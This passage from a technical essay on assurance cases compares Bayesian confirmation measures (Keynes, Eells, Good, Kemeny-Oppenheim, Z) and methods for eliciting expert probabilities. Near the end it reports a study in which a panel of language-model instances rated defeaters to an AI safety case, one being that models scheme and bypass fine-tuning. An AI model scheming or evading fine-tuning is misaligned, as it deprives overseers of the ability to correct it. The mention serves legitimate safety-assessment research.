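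Limits on what the tests can detect can suggest another rival. Karmon describes a fisherman who repeatedly casts a net with a 5 cm mesh into a lake and catches nothing, which is evidence that every fish in the lake is smaller than 5 cm. Similarly, when a test campaign finds no faults, the program may have none, or it may have only faults that such tests cannot catch. Almost any list of rivals to a claim that software is free of faults should include the second possibility.

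### Recording rivals as defeaters

Assurance 2.0 already lets reviewers include objections of this kind in the argument. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how a reviewer can attach a doubt, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here", to any part of an assurance case. Someone then investigates the doubt and either dismisses it or sharpens it into a defeater with a more specific claim. A small, separate argument confirms or refutes the defeater. Until someone refutes it or explicitly accepts it as a residual risk, the method's supporting software treats the affected claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported.

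A rival is one kind of defeater. The whole counterclaim, "the software contains unreachable code", corresponds to what Bloomfield and colleagues call an *exact defeater*, the direct negation of a claim. The rivals are the separate reasons it might be true, and any one of them would be enough to make it true. Developers establish the original claim if they refute every rival and the list is complete. This strategy, called eliminative argumentation, goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting every reason it might be false.

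Many defeaters, such as "The justification for this step is inadequate", are not rivals to the claim, because they can be legitimate objections even if it is true. A reviewer wants to know whether a defeater is true, but someone weighing evidence also needs to know how probable the evidence would be if a rival were true. Recording the rivals as defeaters serves both purposes and lets a later reviewer with the same worry see how the team dealt with it.

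Writing the list is partly a defence against confirmation bias. A developer who believes in the system can easily explain why one would expect good coverage from a sound program. That explanation concerns only P(E|C), and it can be correct even when P(E|not-C) is just as high. A team with five written rivals has to explain why each would probably have produced a different report. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), a collection of notes on self-driving vehicles, recommends using counter-cases and confirmation theory together for this reason. The project had trained 50 engineers in the wider method and had 200 more on a waiting list, which is evidence of demand for the method but not of any effect on bias.

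The people who write the list can also be biased or fail to think of something. The 2024 report on defeaters explains how to record and assess objections but not how to search for them systematically, a task it compares to hazard analysis. In its example, an electrician installs a light and argues that it works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are in order. A reviewer objects that these three checks are not enough, since a bulb that works today may soon wear out. Rechecking the current state of those parts would not have revealed the problem, which was the unclear meaning of "works". The assessor should keep some probability for rivals that nobody has thought of, however long the list becomes.

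## Choosing a measure of support

Once the developers have written down the claim and its rivals, an assessor can weigh the evidence. The earlier examples used the likelihood ratio and its logarithm, which is Good's weight of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several other confirmation measures in their 2022 report. All of these measures give the same answer on whether an item of evidence supports a claim, but they can rank two items differently by how strongly each supports its claim.

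### The measures and the judgements they need

The coverage tests, with their prior of 0.8 and likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1, can illustrate all the measures. The overall probability of the result, P(E), is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the posterior is 0.72/0.74, or 0.973. Logarithms below are to base 10.

The economist John Maynard Keynes compared the posterior with the prior by division, in 1921:

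Keynes = log ( P(C|E) / P(C) )

The posterior is 1.22 times the prior, so the score is 0.085. By Bayes' theorem, an assessor can get the same ratio by judging the evidence instead of the claim:

L-Keynes = log ( P(E|C) / P(E) )

Here 0.9/0.74 is also 1.22. Bloomfield and Rushby like having two forms because assessors can use one to check the other. Suppose an assessor gives the prior as 0.8 and P(E|C) as 0.9, but guesses that P(E) is 0.5. The ratio is then 1.8, which would make the posterior 1.44, and a probability can't exceed 1. The guess must be too low, because programs without unreachable code already contribute 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to P(E).

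Ellery Eells used subtraction in 1982, and his measure also has a likelihood form:

Eells = P(C|E) − P(C)

L-Eells = P(E|C) − P(E)

These give 0.173 and 0.16, so unlike the two forms of Keynes's measure, they are not equal.

To use Good's measure, an assessor has to consider the counterclaim directly:

Good = log ( P(E|C) / P(E|not-C) )

The score is log 9, or 0.954. John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim combined the same two likelihoods differently in 1952:

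Kemeny-Oppenheim = ( P(E|C) − P(E|not-C) ) / ( P(E|C) + P(E|not-C) )

This gives 0.8/1.0 = 0.8. Dividing the top and bottom by P(E|not-C) shows that the measure depends only on the likelihood ratio, LR:

Kemeny-Oppenheim = (LR − 1) / (LR + 1) = 1 − 2 / (LR + 1)

The last expression rises whenever LR rises, so this measure ranks evidence in the same order as Good's. If an assessor gave the claim a prior probability of 0.5, the measure equals the posterior of the claim minus the posterior of the counterclaim, which here is 0.9 − 0.1.

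Carnap's measure, from 1962, is how much more probable it is that the claim and the evidence are both true than it would be if they were unrelated:

Carnap = P(C and E) − P(C) × P(E)

The result is 0.72 − 0.592 = 0.128. Finally, the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji compared the logarithms of the posterior and the prior:

Shogenji = 1 − log P(C|E) / log P(C)

This gives 0.877. On every measure, a score of zero means that the evidence leaves the probability of the claim unchanged, but the highest and lowest possible scores differ:

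| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Coverage tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes, L-Keynes | −∞ | log 1/P(C) | 0.085 |
| Eells | −P(C) | 1 − P(C) | 0.173 |
| L-Eells | −P(E) | 1 − P(E) | 0.160 |
| Good | −∞ | ∞ | 0.954 |
| Kemeny-Oppenheim | −1 | 1 | 0.800 |
| Carnap | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.128 |
| Shogenji | −∞ | 1 | 0.877 |

Scores on different measures are not comparable, so the 0.954 in this table does not indicate more support than the 0.085. Philosophers often call Keynes's measure the log-ratio measure, Eells's the difference measure and Good's the log-likelihood measure.

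### Why irrelevant details should not change the score

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer measures that meet three conditions:

1. The score depends only on the posterior and the prior.
2. For a given prior, a higher posterior gives a higher score.
3. For a given posterior, a higher prior gives a lower score.

The third condition needs an exception for proof. If the posterior is exactly 1, the Kemeny-Oppenheim score is 1 whatever the prior was.

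Carnap's measure and L-Eells fail the first condition because they also depend on P(E). *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity* (Vassend, 2014) repeats an argument by David Atkinson against this dependence. Suppose the coverage report also records that a coin toss landed heads. The coin has nothing to do with the software, so the posterior stays at 0.973. But the combined evidence is half as probable as the coverage result alone, which halves Carnap's score from 0.128 to 0.064 and L-Eells from 0.16 to 0.08. Keynes's measure is unaffected because the coin halves both P(E|C) and P(E).

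Real test reports are full of such details, including times, serial numbers and the names of the testers. With Carnap's measure, a team could lower its score by keeping better records. The difference between the two likelihoods, P(E|C) − P(E|not-C), has the same fault. For the coverage tests, the coin reduces it from 0.8 to 0.4. An assessor who has estimated both likelihoods should therefore divide them rather than subtract.

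*A Note on Confirmation and Matthew Properties* (Roche, 2014) points out that a measure that depends on P(E) can also give a large change in belief a low score. Carnap's measure equals P(E) multiplied by Eells's measure. Suppose a rare result, with a probability of 0.01, raises the probability of a claim from 0.1 to 0.9, while a common result, with a probability of 0.5, raises that of another claim from 0.5 to 0.6. Carnap's measure gives the rare result 0.008 and the common one 0.05.

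### Thresholds and joined claims

Shogenji added a fourth condition, which applies to two claims that are independent of each other both before and after the evidence. If both claims score above some threshold, the claim that joins them with "and" must also score above it, and if both score below it, the joined claim must too. Shogenji calls measures that meet all four conditions *justification measures*.

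Good's measure fails this condition, which is awkward for assurance. Suppose a test campaign raises the probability of each of two independent claims from 0.5 to 0.9, a likelihood ratio of 9. The probability that both are true rises from 0.25 to 0.81, a ratio of 12.8. An assessor who required a ratio of at least 10 would reject each claim separately but accept their conjunction, and could then deduce each claim from it.

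Eells's measure can fail in the opposite direction. If evidence raises the probability of each of two independent claims from 0.1 to 0.5, each scores 0.40, but the joined claim rises from 0.01 to only 0.25 and scores 0.24. On Shogenji's measure, the two claims that rose from 0.5 to 0.9 score 0.85 each, and so does the joined claim. The probabilities of independent claims multiply, so their logarithms add, and the joined claim always scores between its parts, or the same as them if their scores are equal. Atkinson showed in *Confirmation and justification. A commentary on Shogenji's measure* (2012) that Shogenji's measure ranks claims in the same order as the most general measure that meets this requirement about thresholds.

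Bloomfield and Rushby know of this condition but generally accept measures that fail it. They also require each part of a joined claim to have its own support, which already prevents the mistake in the example. An assessor who follows this rule weighs the two claims separately and rejects both.

### When strong support gives opposite rankings

Bloomfield and Rushby also argue more generally that the choice need not be a worry, because assessors usually look for strong support and the measures are likely to agree about that. The measures certainly agree when an assessor compares two items of evidence for the same claim from the same prior. Every measure that meets the first two conditions will then give a higher score to the item with the higher posterior.

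The argument is less reliable when the claims have different priors. Suppose that evidence raises one claim from 0.9 to 0.999 and another from 0.1 to 0.5:

| Measure | From 0.9 to 0.999 | From 0.1 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.05 | 0.95 |
| Kemeny-Oppenheim | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Shogenji | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Keynes | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Eells | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Both items are fairly strong evidence, with likelihood ratios of 111 for the claim that reached 0.999 and 9 for the claim that reached 0.5. The evidence for the first claim scores higher on Good's measure, the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure and Shogenji's, while the evidence for the second scores higher on Keynes's and Eells's. The rise to 0.999 cuts the probability that the first claim is false from one in ten to one in a thousand, but it makes the claim only 1.11 times as probable as before.

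In the philosophical literature, David Glass and Mark McCartney compared a similar pair, a rise in probability from 2/3 to 76/77 and a rise from 1/10 to 19/25. The likelihood ratios are 38 and 28.5, so Good's measure is higher for the rise to 76/77. Roche notes in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure* that Keynes's and Eells's measures are both higher for the rise to 19/25.

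This disagreement is likely to matter in assurance, where priors are often high. Because the posterior cannot exceed 1, Keynes's measure cannot exceed log(1/P(C)) and Eells's cannot exceed 1 − P(C), however good the evidence is.

| Prior | Highest possible Keynes score | Highest possible Eells score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
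| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Suppose a team required every item of evidence to score at least 0.5 on Keynes's measure. Even a mathematical proof would score below the threshold if the claim had started with a probability of 0.5. A threshold that evidence could meet for claims that start at 0.98 would let through almost any evidence for claims that start at 0.1.

Near its ceiling, Keynes's measure also becomes insensitive to the quality of the evidence. If the coverage tool were much more reliable, the assessor might lower P(E|not-C) from 0.1 to 0.01. The likelihood ratio would rise from 9 to 90 and Good's score from 0.95 to 1.95, but Keynes's score only from 0.085 to 0.096. An assessor using the likelihood form of Keynes's measure would need to notice that P(E) had fallen from 0.740 to 0.722, and few people can judge a probability that finely.

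The wording of the claim can also affect how strong the evidence appears. In an example by George Schlesinger that Roche discusses, engineers believe that an aircraft has a one-in-a-billion chance of crashing on a flight, then revise this to one in a hundred when an inspection reveals a flaw. Keynes's measure gives the inspection a score of 7.0 for the claim "the aircraft will crash" and −0.004 for "the aircraft will not crash". On Good's measure, the scores are 7.0 and −7.0. Since people can state a safety property either as the absence of a failure or as a failure that must be ruled out, assessors need a measure that leads to the same judgement for both wordings.

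### Measure sensitivity

*The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation* (Fitelson, 1999) showed that many well-known arguments in confirmation theory hold only for some measures of confirmation. Fitelson called this the problem of *measure sensitivity*.

One of these arguments concerns padding a claim with something irrelevant. An example is the longer claim that the software contains no unreachable code and always responds within its deadline, which the coverage tests raised from 0.40 to 0.49. Most philosophers think the tests should support it less than the original claim:

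| Measure | Original claim | Longer claim |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Eells | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Keynes | 0.085 | 0.085 |

The developers can add the claim about deadlines without reducing their score on Keynes's measure. That measure compares only the probability of the coverage result under the claim with P(E), and the result is just as probable under the longer claim as under the original. Their score on Good's measure falls sharply because the counterclaim now includes programs that have no unreachable code but respond too slowly, and these would probably reach the coverage target too.

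Fitelson compared the measures of Keynes, Eells, Good and Carnap. Eells's measure was compatible with all the arguments Fitelson examined, and he found compelling reasons to prefer it to Keynes's but none to prefer it to Good's. This left open the possibility that a single measure could satisfy everyone.

*The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux* (Brössel, 2013) compares nine measures against six requirements drawn from four arguments in the literature. No measure can meet all six, because two of them contradict each other. One is that evidence which proves a claim should always receive the highest possible score. The other, from the philosopher Franz Huber, is that when two claims are about equally probable after the evidence, the one that was less probable beforehand should score higher because it is more informative.

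The two requirements conflict when a playing card is reported to be the ace of hearts. The report proves both that the card is an ace and that it is red. The requirement about proof requires both claims to get the same maximum score, but Huber's requires "it is an ace" to score higher because its prior probability was 1/13, compared with 1/2 for "it is red". Good's measure meets the requirement about proof, while Eells's meets Huber's.

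Brössel concludes that philosophers must either give up one of the arguments or accept that different measures capture different kinds of support. The requirement about proof seems more useful for assurance. Huber's requirement is meant for scientists, who want theories that are informative as well as true. An assessor already has a particular claim to judge and has no reason to give a conclusive test less weight because its result was expected.

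### Whether differences between scores mean anything

Most of this debate concerns only how a measure ranks evidence. Assessors often also want to say, for example, that one item is much stronger than another. This requires an interval scale, on which a given difference between scores means the same thing everywhere, as it does for temperature in degrees Celsius.

Vassend argues that only Good's measure could give scores whose differences are meaningful. He starts from the fact that probabilities are imprecise. If someone puts the chance of rain at 75%, a person who says 74% or 76% is just as reasonable. For differences between scores to be meaningful, such small variations should change the score by the same amount whatever the initial probability.

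The argument then depends on what counts as a small variation. Adding 0.05 is a small change to a probability of 0.5 but a very large one to 0.00001. Changing each probability by the same percentage avoids this problem but treats a claim and its negation differently. If a claim has a probability of 0.01, a 10% change is 0.001 for the claim and 0.099 for its negation. Vassend therefore makes the variation in a probability x proportional to x(1 − x), which is small near both 0 and 1 and the same for a claim and its negation.

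For a variation of that size to have the same effect everywhere, the slope of the score must be proportional to 1/(x(1 − x)). The function with this slope is the logarithm of the odds, log (x/(1 − x)). This applies to both the prior and the posterior, and the score must be zero when they are equal, so the only possibility is a positive constant k times the difference:

score = k × (log posterior odds − log prior odds)

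This is Good's measure, apart from the choice of k, which only sets the units. If Vassend had used equal additions, he would have arrived at Eells's measure, and with equal percentages, at Keynes's. He also concludes only that if any confirmation measure is an interval scale, it is Good's, and perhaps none is. The argument still gives anyone who wants to compare the sizes of scores a good reason to prefer Good's measure.

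It also distinguishes Good's measure from the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure, even though the two always rank evidence in the same order. Likelihood ratios of 9, 99 and 999 score 0.95, 2.00 and 3.00 on Good's measure, but 0.80, 0.98 and 0.998 on the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure, which gives very strong items of evidence almost the same score. Vassend, in *Confirmation and the ordinal equivalence thesis*, argues that philosophers are wrong to treat two measures as equivalent whenever they rank evidence alike. One of his reasons is that two such measures can still rank average scores differently.

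The choice of measure could affect how a team plans its tests. Suppose that, if the software is sound, test A always gives a result with a likelihood ratio of 9, while test B gives a ratio of 99 half of the time and an uninformative ratio of 1 the other half. Test B has a slightly higher average on Good's measure (1.00 against 0.95), but test A has a much higher average on the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure (0.80 against 0.49).

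### Measure Z, the share of doubt removed

Because Eells's measure has a ceiling of 1 − P(C), one can express each score as a share of that ceiling. This gives the measure Z, which Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, proposed as the best account of confirmation:

Z = ( P(C|E) − P(C) ) / ( 1 − P(C) ) if the evidence raises the probability of the claim

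Z = ( P(C|E) − P(C) ) / P(C) if the evidence lowers it

The scores run from −1 to 1. When evidence supports a claim, Z is the share of the remaining doubt that it removes. The coverage tests reduce the doubt from 0.2 to 0.027, so Z is 0.86. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the doubt and scores 0.5. (Dividing Keynes's measure by its own ceiling gives Shogenji's measure.)

Crupi and colleagues give four examples in which eight older measures produce eight different orders. Three of those measures are compared with Z here:

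| Prior and posterior | Keynes | Eells | Good | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.32 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.36 | 0.31 |
| 0.15 to 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 to 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 1.32 | 0.93 |

Keynes's measure and Z rank the four cases in exactly opposite orders.

The theoretical case for Z is that it extends logical proof to partial support. In logic, if one statement rules out another, the second also rules out the first. Crupi and colleagues think near-incompatibility should be symmetric too. Suppose one device reports that a card is an ace and another reports that the same card is a face card, and each is 95% accurate. The reports almost contradict each other, so each should count equally against the other. Z gives −0.47 in both directions, while the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure gives −0.37 in one and −0.33 in the other. This may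 be a good reason for a philosopher to prefer Z, but it is of little use to an assessor, who asks how test results bear on a claim and hardly ever the reverse.

Crupi and colleagues also tested the measures against people's judgements. An experimenter secretly chose one of two urns at random, one with 30 black balls and 10 white, the other with 15 black and 25 white. For each of 10 balls drawn from the chosen urn, 26 participants judged how much it affected the hypothesis that the balls came from a given urn. Z's average correlation with their judgements was 0.76 for one urn and 0.78 for the other, compared with 0.74 and 0.75 for the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure and 0.57 and 0.59 for Eells's. The posterior's correlations were only 0.49 and 0.51, so people were judging something other than how probable the urn was. Z's lead over the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure was not statistically reliable for one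 of the urns. Drawing balls from urns of known contents is also much simpler than assessing software.

The main dispute about Z concerns evidence against a claim. Suppose the coverage tests fall short of their target, and that this has a probability of 0.1 if the software has no unreachable code and 0.9 if it has some. The probability of the original claim falls from 0.8 to 0.31, and that of the longer claim about code and deadlines falls from 0.40 to 0.15. Z is −0.62 for both claims, but Good's measure is −0.95 for the original claim and −0.56 for the longer one, so adding the irrelevant part about deadlines makes the bad result look less damaging on Good's measure.

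Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant Conjunction*, count this in favour of Z, because nobody should be able to weaken unfavourable evidence by adding unrelated claims. Others see the same behaviour as a fault. One of Brössel's six requirements is that irrelevant additions should weaken evidence against a claim just as they weaken evidence for it. Glass and McCartney reject Z because, when evidence lowers the probability of two claims, Z gives them the same score if they make the evidence equally probable, even if their counterclaims give it very different probabilities. In the coverage example, the poor result has a probability of 0.9 under the counterclaim to the original claim and only 0.37 under the counterclaim to the longer one. Neither side's argument should determine the choice of measure for assurance, since developers can avoid the problem by stating the two claims separately.

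A more practical drawback of Z is that it would give different scores, 0.80 and 0.89, to the two assessors who agreed on a likelihood ratio of 9 but started at 0.5 and 0.98. Their Keynes scores would differ proportionally more, at 0.26 and 0.008. Only Good's measure and the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure would each give both assessors the same score.

### Which measure to use

Good's measure is the best default for comparing the strength of evidence across an assurance case. It has no upper bound, evidence for a claim counts equally against its negation, and assessors who disagree about the prior can still agree on the score. It also makes them consider P(E|not-C), which a team that believes in its system is most likely to neglect.

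Roche makes a serious objection to treating Good's measure as the only correct one. He argues that the likelihood ratio is not an adequate measure of support if "support" means how far the evidence raises the probability of a claim. In that sense, a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 is larger than a rise from 0.9 to 0.999. But an assessor usually wants to know how well the evidence distinguishes the claim from the counterclaim, and the likelihood ratio is the right measure of that.

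Eells's measure is better for calculating how evidence changes expected losses. When a claim would cost £10 million if it were false, raising its probability from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the expected loss by £4 million, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.999 reduces the loss by only £990,000. Schlesinger contrasted the flawed aircraft with a military glider mission, where a weather report raises the risk of death from 26% to 27%. He thought the aircraft inspection was much stronger evidence than the weather report, and Good's scores of 7.0 and 0.02 are consistent with that judgement. But someone counting expected deaths should treat the two changes alike, because each adds about one death per hundred people exposed.

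The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure is convenient when a report needs a scale from −1 to 1, or when the evidence rules out the counterclaim and Good's score becomes infinite. Assessors should not add or average Kemeny-Oppenheim scores. Z suits a claim that is already probable, when a reader wants to know how much of the remaining doubt a further test would remove. Shogenji's measure is worth considering if a team insists on applying one threshold to both single and joined claims.

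Bloomfield and Rushby suggest evaluating Keynes's measure first, against a threshold chosen by numerical experiment, and then using a measure such as Good's to check how well the evidence discriminates against counterclaims. The two forms of Keynes's measure are useful for catching inconsistent judgements, but its ceiling makes it a poor choice for a single threshold across claims with different priors. The team should record its choice of measure before calculating any scores, because otherwise somebody could try several and report the one that makes a favoured item of evidence look strongest.

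The record should also include the formula, because "weight" has two established meanings. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes used it for the amount of relevant evidence, which grows with each new item, favourable or not. Suppose one test has a likelihood ratio of 9 and a second, independent test has a ratio of 1/9. Their combined weight in Good's sense is zero, which returns the assessor to the prior, but the weight in Keynes's sense has increased because the assessor now has two relevant results.

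## Eliciting the probabilities from people

Good's measure needs only P(E|C) and P(E|not-C), but in most assurance cases somebody has to supply them from judgement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that Bloomfield and Rushby explain how to use these numbers but not how to obtain them. The result can depend on how a team words its questions and what scale it offers for the answers, so the team should decide both before asking anyone.

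### Which questions to ask

An expert on the coverage tests could answer five questions:

| Probability | Question |
|---|---|
| Prior | Of 100 programs developed like this one, how many would have no unreachable code? |
| Likelihood under the claim | Of 100 such programs with no unreachable code, how many would reach the coverage target? |
| Likelihood under the counterclaim | Of 100 such programs with some unreachable code, how many would reach it? |
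| Overall probability of the evidence | Of 100 such programs, whatever they contain, how many would reach it? |
| Posterior | Of 100 such programs that reached the target, how many would have no unreachable code? |

The first three answers determine the other two, which are still useful as checks. Bloomfield and Rushby see value in asking for more than the minimum, because the assessor has to look at the evidence differently for each measure.

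They also consider likelihoods easier to judge than posteriors. To estimate P(C|E), people have to consider everything that could have produced a report and how common each of those things is. They tend to forget how common each one is, as they did in the disease test.

The argument is weaker for P(E|not-C), because a program can have unreachable code for many reasons and each may lead to a different report. Some experts also have experience that bears directly on the posterior. For example, an assessor who has followed 50 programs after they reached full coverage may know how many turned out to have unreachable code. *Assessing confidence* describes interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of quantifying confidence and only one had a positive view. That practitioner had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful opinions on both priors and "post-conditions",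 presumably posteriors.

The questions should describe the evidence as "reached the target" rather than "covered 98.3% of the structure", because any exact figure is improbable whether or not the claim is true, and few people can compare two tiny probabilities. It is also better to ask before the tests run. Someone who has read a good report will find it hard to imagine being surprised by it, and is likely to set P(E|not-C) too high or too low depending on what they now believe about the program. If the tests have already run, the team can ask an engineer who has not seen the results.

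### Numbers, words and informal reasoning

Assurance 2.0 allows three levels of rigour. At the most rigorous level, experts estimate each probability numerically, for example by setting a pointer on a red, white and green scale, and software calculates the measures. At the least rigorous level, nobody estimates anything, but the written justification for the evidence must still address how far the evidence raises belief in the claim or distinguishes the claim from others. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer that assessors evaluate specific measures but do not insist on it.

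Between the two, experts choose from a list of words, and the software replaces each word with a representative number. Bloomfield and Rushby call their example a five-level scale, although it has six labels:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 |
| Very confident | 0.99 |
| Confident | 0.9 |
| Neutral | 0.5 |
| Surprised (if this is true) | 0.1 |
| Very surprised | 0.01 |

Their prototype software, Clarissa/ASCE, has experimental widgets that calculate and display the measures from such answers. An assessor can attach a measure to a piece of evidence and mark the step as accepted once the score passes a threshold. In the project slides *Confidence Measures for Assurance Cases in CLARISSA*, Rushby (2022) adds that the measures make it possible to check whether an evaluator's judgements are consistent.

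An engineer who would refuse to write "0.1" may readily say "I'd be surprised", but people use the same words for different probabilities. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where different readings of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure. The man who wrote it later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against success. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that numbers can mislead. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low, even though engineers had serious qualitative concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

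Giving each word a fixed number removes the ambiguity only if the expert can see the number when choosing the word. Otherwise the software uses one reading of "surprised" and hides the possibility that the expert meant another.

### Where the scale decides the result

The words for the two likelihoods produce these likelihood ratios:

| If the claim is true | Neutral if it is false | Surprised if it is false | Very surprised if it is false |
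|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Very confident | 1.98 | 9.9 | 99 |
| Confident | 1.8 | 9 | 90 |

The ratio depends mostly on the expert's answer about the counterclaim, which is the hardest answer to give. Changing that answer from "surprised" to "very surprised" multiplies the ratio by ten, while changing the answer about the claim from "confident" to "certain" raises it by only a ninth.

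The table has no ratio between 10 and 90. An expert who thinks 3% of programs with unreachable code would reach the target should get a ratio of 30, but has to choose between words that give 9 and 90. For the same reason, thresholds of 20 and 80 would both accept the evidence if the expert said "very surprised" and reject it otherwise.

The number assigned to a phrase affects the result just as much. If the team had defined "very surprised" as 0.001, the ratio would be 900 instead of 90. The evidence would then meet a required minimum ratio of 100 that it would otherwise fail, although nobody had changed their mind about the software.

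The numbers assigned to the verbal terms can change how items of evidence rank, as well as their scores. This weakens a reply that Bloomfield and Rushby could make, that the numbers are only representative and the scores are for comparing items of evidence. Suppose one result is "neutral" if its claim is true and "very surprising" if it is false, and another is "certain" and "surprising". The ratios are 50 and 10. If "very surprising" meant 0.06 instead of 0.01, which is a plausible reading, the first ratio would drop to 8.3 and the second item would look stronger.

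The word "certain" causes a different problem because it stands for a probability of 1. If an expert is certain of a claim beforehand, no evidence can lower that prior. An expert who becomes certain afterwards gives the evidence an infinite score on Good's measure. The scale also has no word for a probability of 0, which the negation of a certain claim would have. A team could replace 1 with a figure such as 0.999, but that figure would be arbitrary too.

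Bloomfield and Rushby's example shows how easily someone can misread a score. An expert starts out neutral about a claim (0.5) and becomes confident (0.9) after seeing the evidence. Keynes's measure is log(0.9/0.5), or 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm". But a claim that starts at 0.5 cannot score more than 0.30, so 0.26 is 85% of the maximum. They suggest following up with L-Keynes or Good's measure, but L-Keynes can't help because it must also be 0.26 if the expert's answers are consistent. Good's measure gives 0.95 for this change and 2.00 if the expert becomes very confident instead, so it can still separate good evidence from very good evidence.

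### Checking the answers against each other

Since both forms of Keynes's measure must give the same score, software can alert an expert whose answers disagree. If the expert answers in words, though, the two forms may disagree only because of rounding. Suppose evidence moves an expert from confident (0.9) to very confident (0.99) in a claim, and the expert was confident (0.9) of seeing this evidence if the claim was true. The ratio of posterior to prior is 0.99/0.9 = 1.1, so P(E) should be 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. The nearest word is "confident", which sets P(E) to 0.9. Keynes's measure then gives 0.04, indicating slight support, and L-Keynes gives 0, indicating none. A tool that works from words has to tolerate differences of this size.

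A second check is that P(E) cannot be less than P(E|C) × P(C). The guess of 0.5 for the coverage tests broke this limit. If an expert is 90% confident of the claim and 90% confident that a sound program would reach the target, P(E) is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the expert cannot also say that reaching the target would be a surprise overall. This mistake is easy to make because Bloomfield and Rushby recommend evidence whose occurrence would be surprising "in the absence of C", and it is easy to overlook that last condition. The condition is essential because, when a claim is probable and predicts the evidence, the evidence should be surprising only if we suppose the claim is false.

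P(E) must lie between the two likelihoods, P(E | C) and P(E | ¬C), because it is their average, weighted by the probabilities of the claim and the counterclaim. When the claim is probable, P(E) is close to P(E | C), so asking the expert for P(E) mainly tests their arithmetic. It is usually better to calculate P(E) from the other answers and ask the expert whether the result looks absurd.

Asking for the posterior is a more useful check. An expert who is neutral beforehand and gives likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1 should end up at 0.9. If the expert instead reports 0.99, the likelihood ratio would have to be 99, which puts P(E|not-C) at about 0.009 if P(E|C) stays at 0.9. The check shows that the answers conflict but not which of them is wrong. The expert should go back to the written list of rivals and ask how often each would produce this report, rather than adjust whichever number is easiest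 to change. The team should also keep the original answers, because someone could otherwise revise them until the score was high enough. Agreement means more if the team asks for the posterior on a different day, when the expert is less able to work it out from the earlier answers.

Listing rival hypotheses does not by itself make people's probabilities coherent. Intelligence analysts use a technique called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which they write out the rival explanations and mark how well each item of evidence fits each one. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) had 227 participants assign probabilities to two hypotheses using evidence of varying reliability. Participants who used the technique gave no more coherent probabilities than those who used no technique.

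### Coherent answers that are wrong

Suppose an optimistic developer gives a prior of 0.5, likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.01, a P(E) of 0.455 and a posterior of 0.99. These answers pass every check. But if 30% of programs with unreachable code would reach the target, the likelihood ratio is 3 instead of 90 and the posterior should be 0.75. The checks cannot detect this error because the laws of probability constrain only how the answers fit together, not how often coverage tools fail.

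Detecting this kind of error requires information from outside the expert's own thinking, such as the expert's record on similar questions. In Roger Cooke's method for combining expert judgements, which grew out of risk studies for hazardous technologies, experts also answer questions whose answers the analysts already know, and the analysts give more weight to those who do well.

The team could also experiment by planting unreachable branches in copies of the program, running the campaign on each and counting how many still reach the target. A small trial can show that a low estimate is wrong, but gives only weak support for a correct one. If none of 20 copies reaches the target, the 95% upper limit on the true proportion is still 14%. Supporting a figure of 0.01 to the same standard would take about 300 copies, none of them reaching the target. Even then, the planted branches might be easier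 to detect than the ones developers leave by accident.

Asking several experts exposes disagreement, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they share training, tools or an employer. *Assessing confidence* includes an extreme case, in which all 50 experts were instances of one language model, GPT-4o-mini, in 40 assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points.

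On 100 resolved forecasting questions, this panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. The panel avoided extreme probabilities, which can improve calibration without doing much to separate events that happen from events that don't. The humans had one advantage, since their forecasts could use more recent information.

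The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters to an AI safety case would be sustained. It put seven of them between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning, at 19%. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points. The procedure is therefore reproducible, but all 50 consultations used the same model, so they may share the same mistake. The panel judged how likely the defeaters were to be true, but to weigh evidence, an assessor also needs to judge how probable the evidence would be if they were true.

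Bloomfield and Rushby say they "plucked from the air" the probabilities in one of their worked examples. They value such exercises mainly for showing how the quantities relate to each other. For an assessor, this means changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the decision changes.

### The Linda problem

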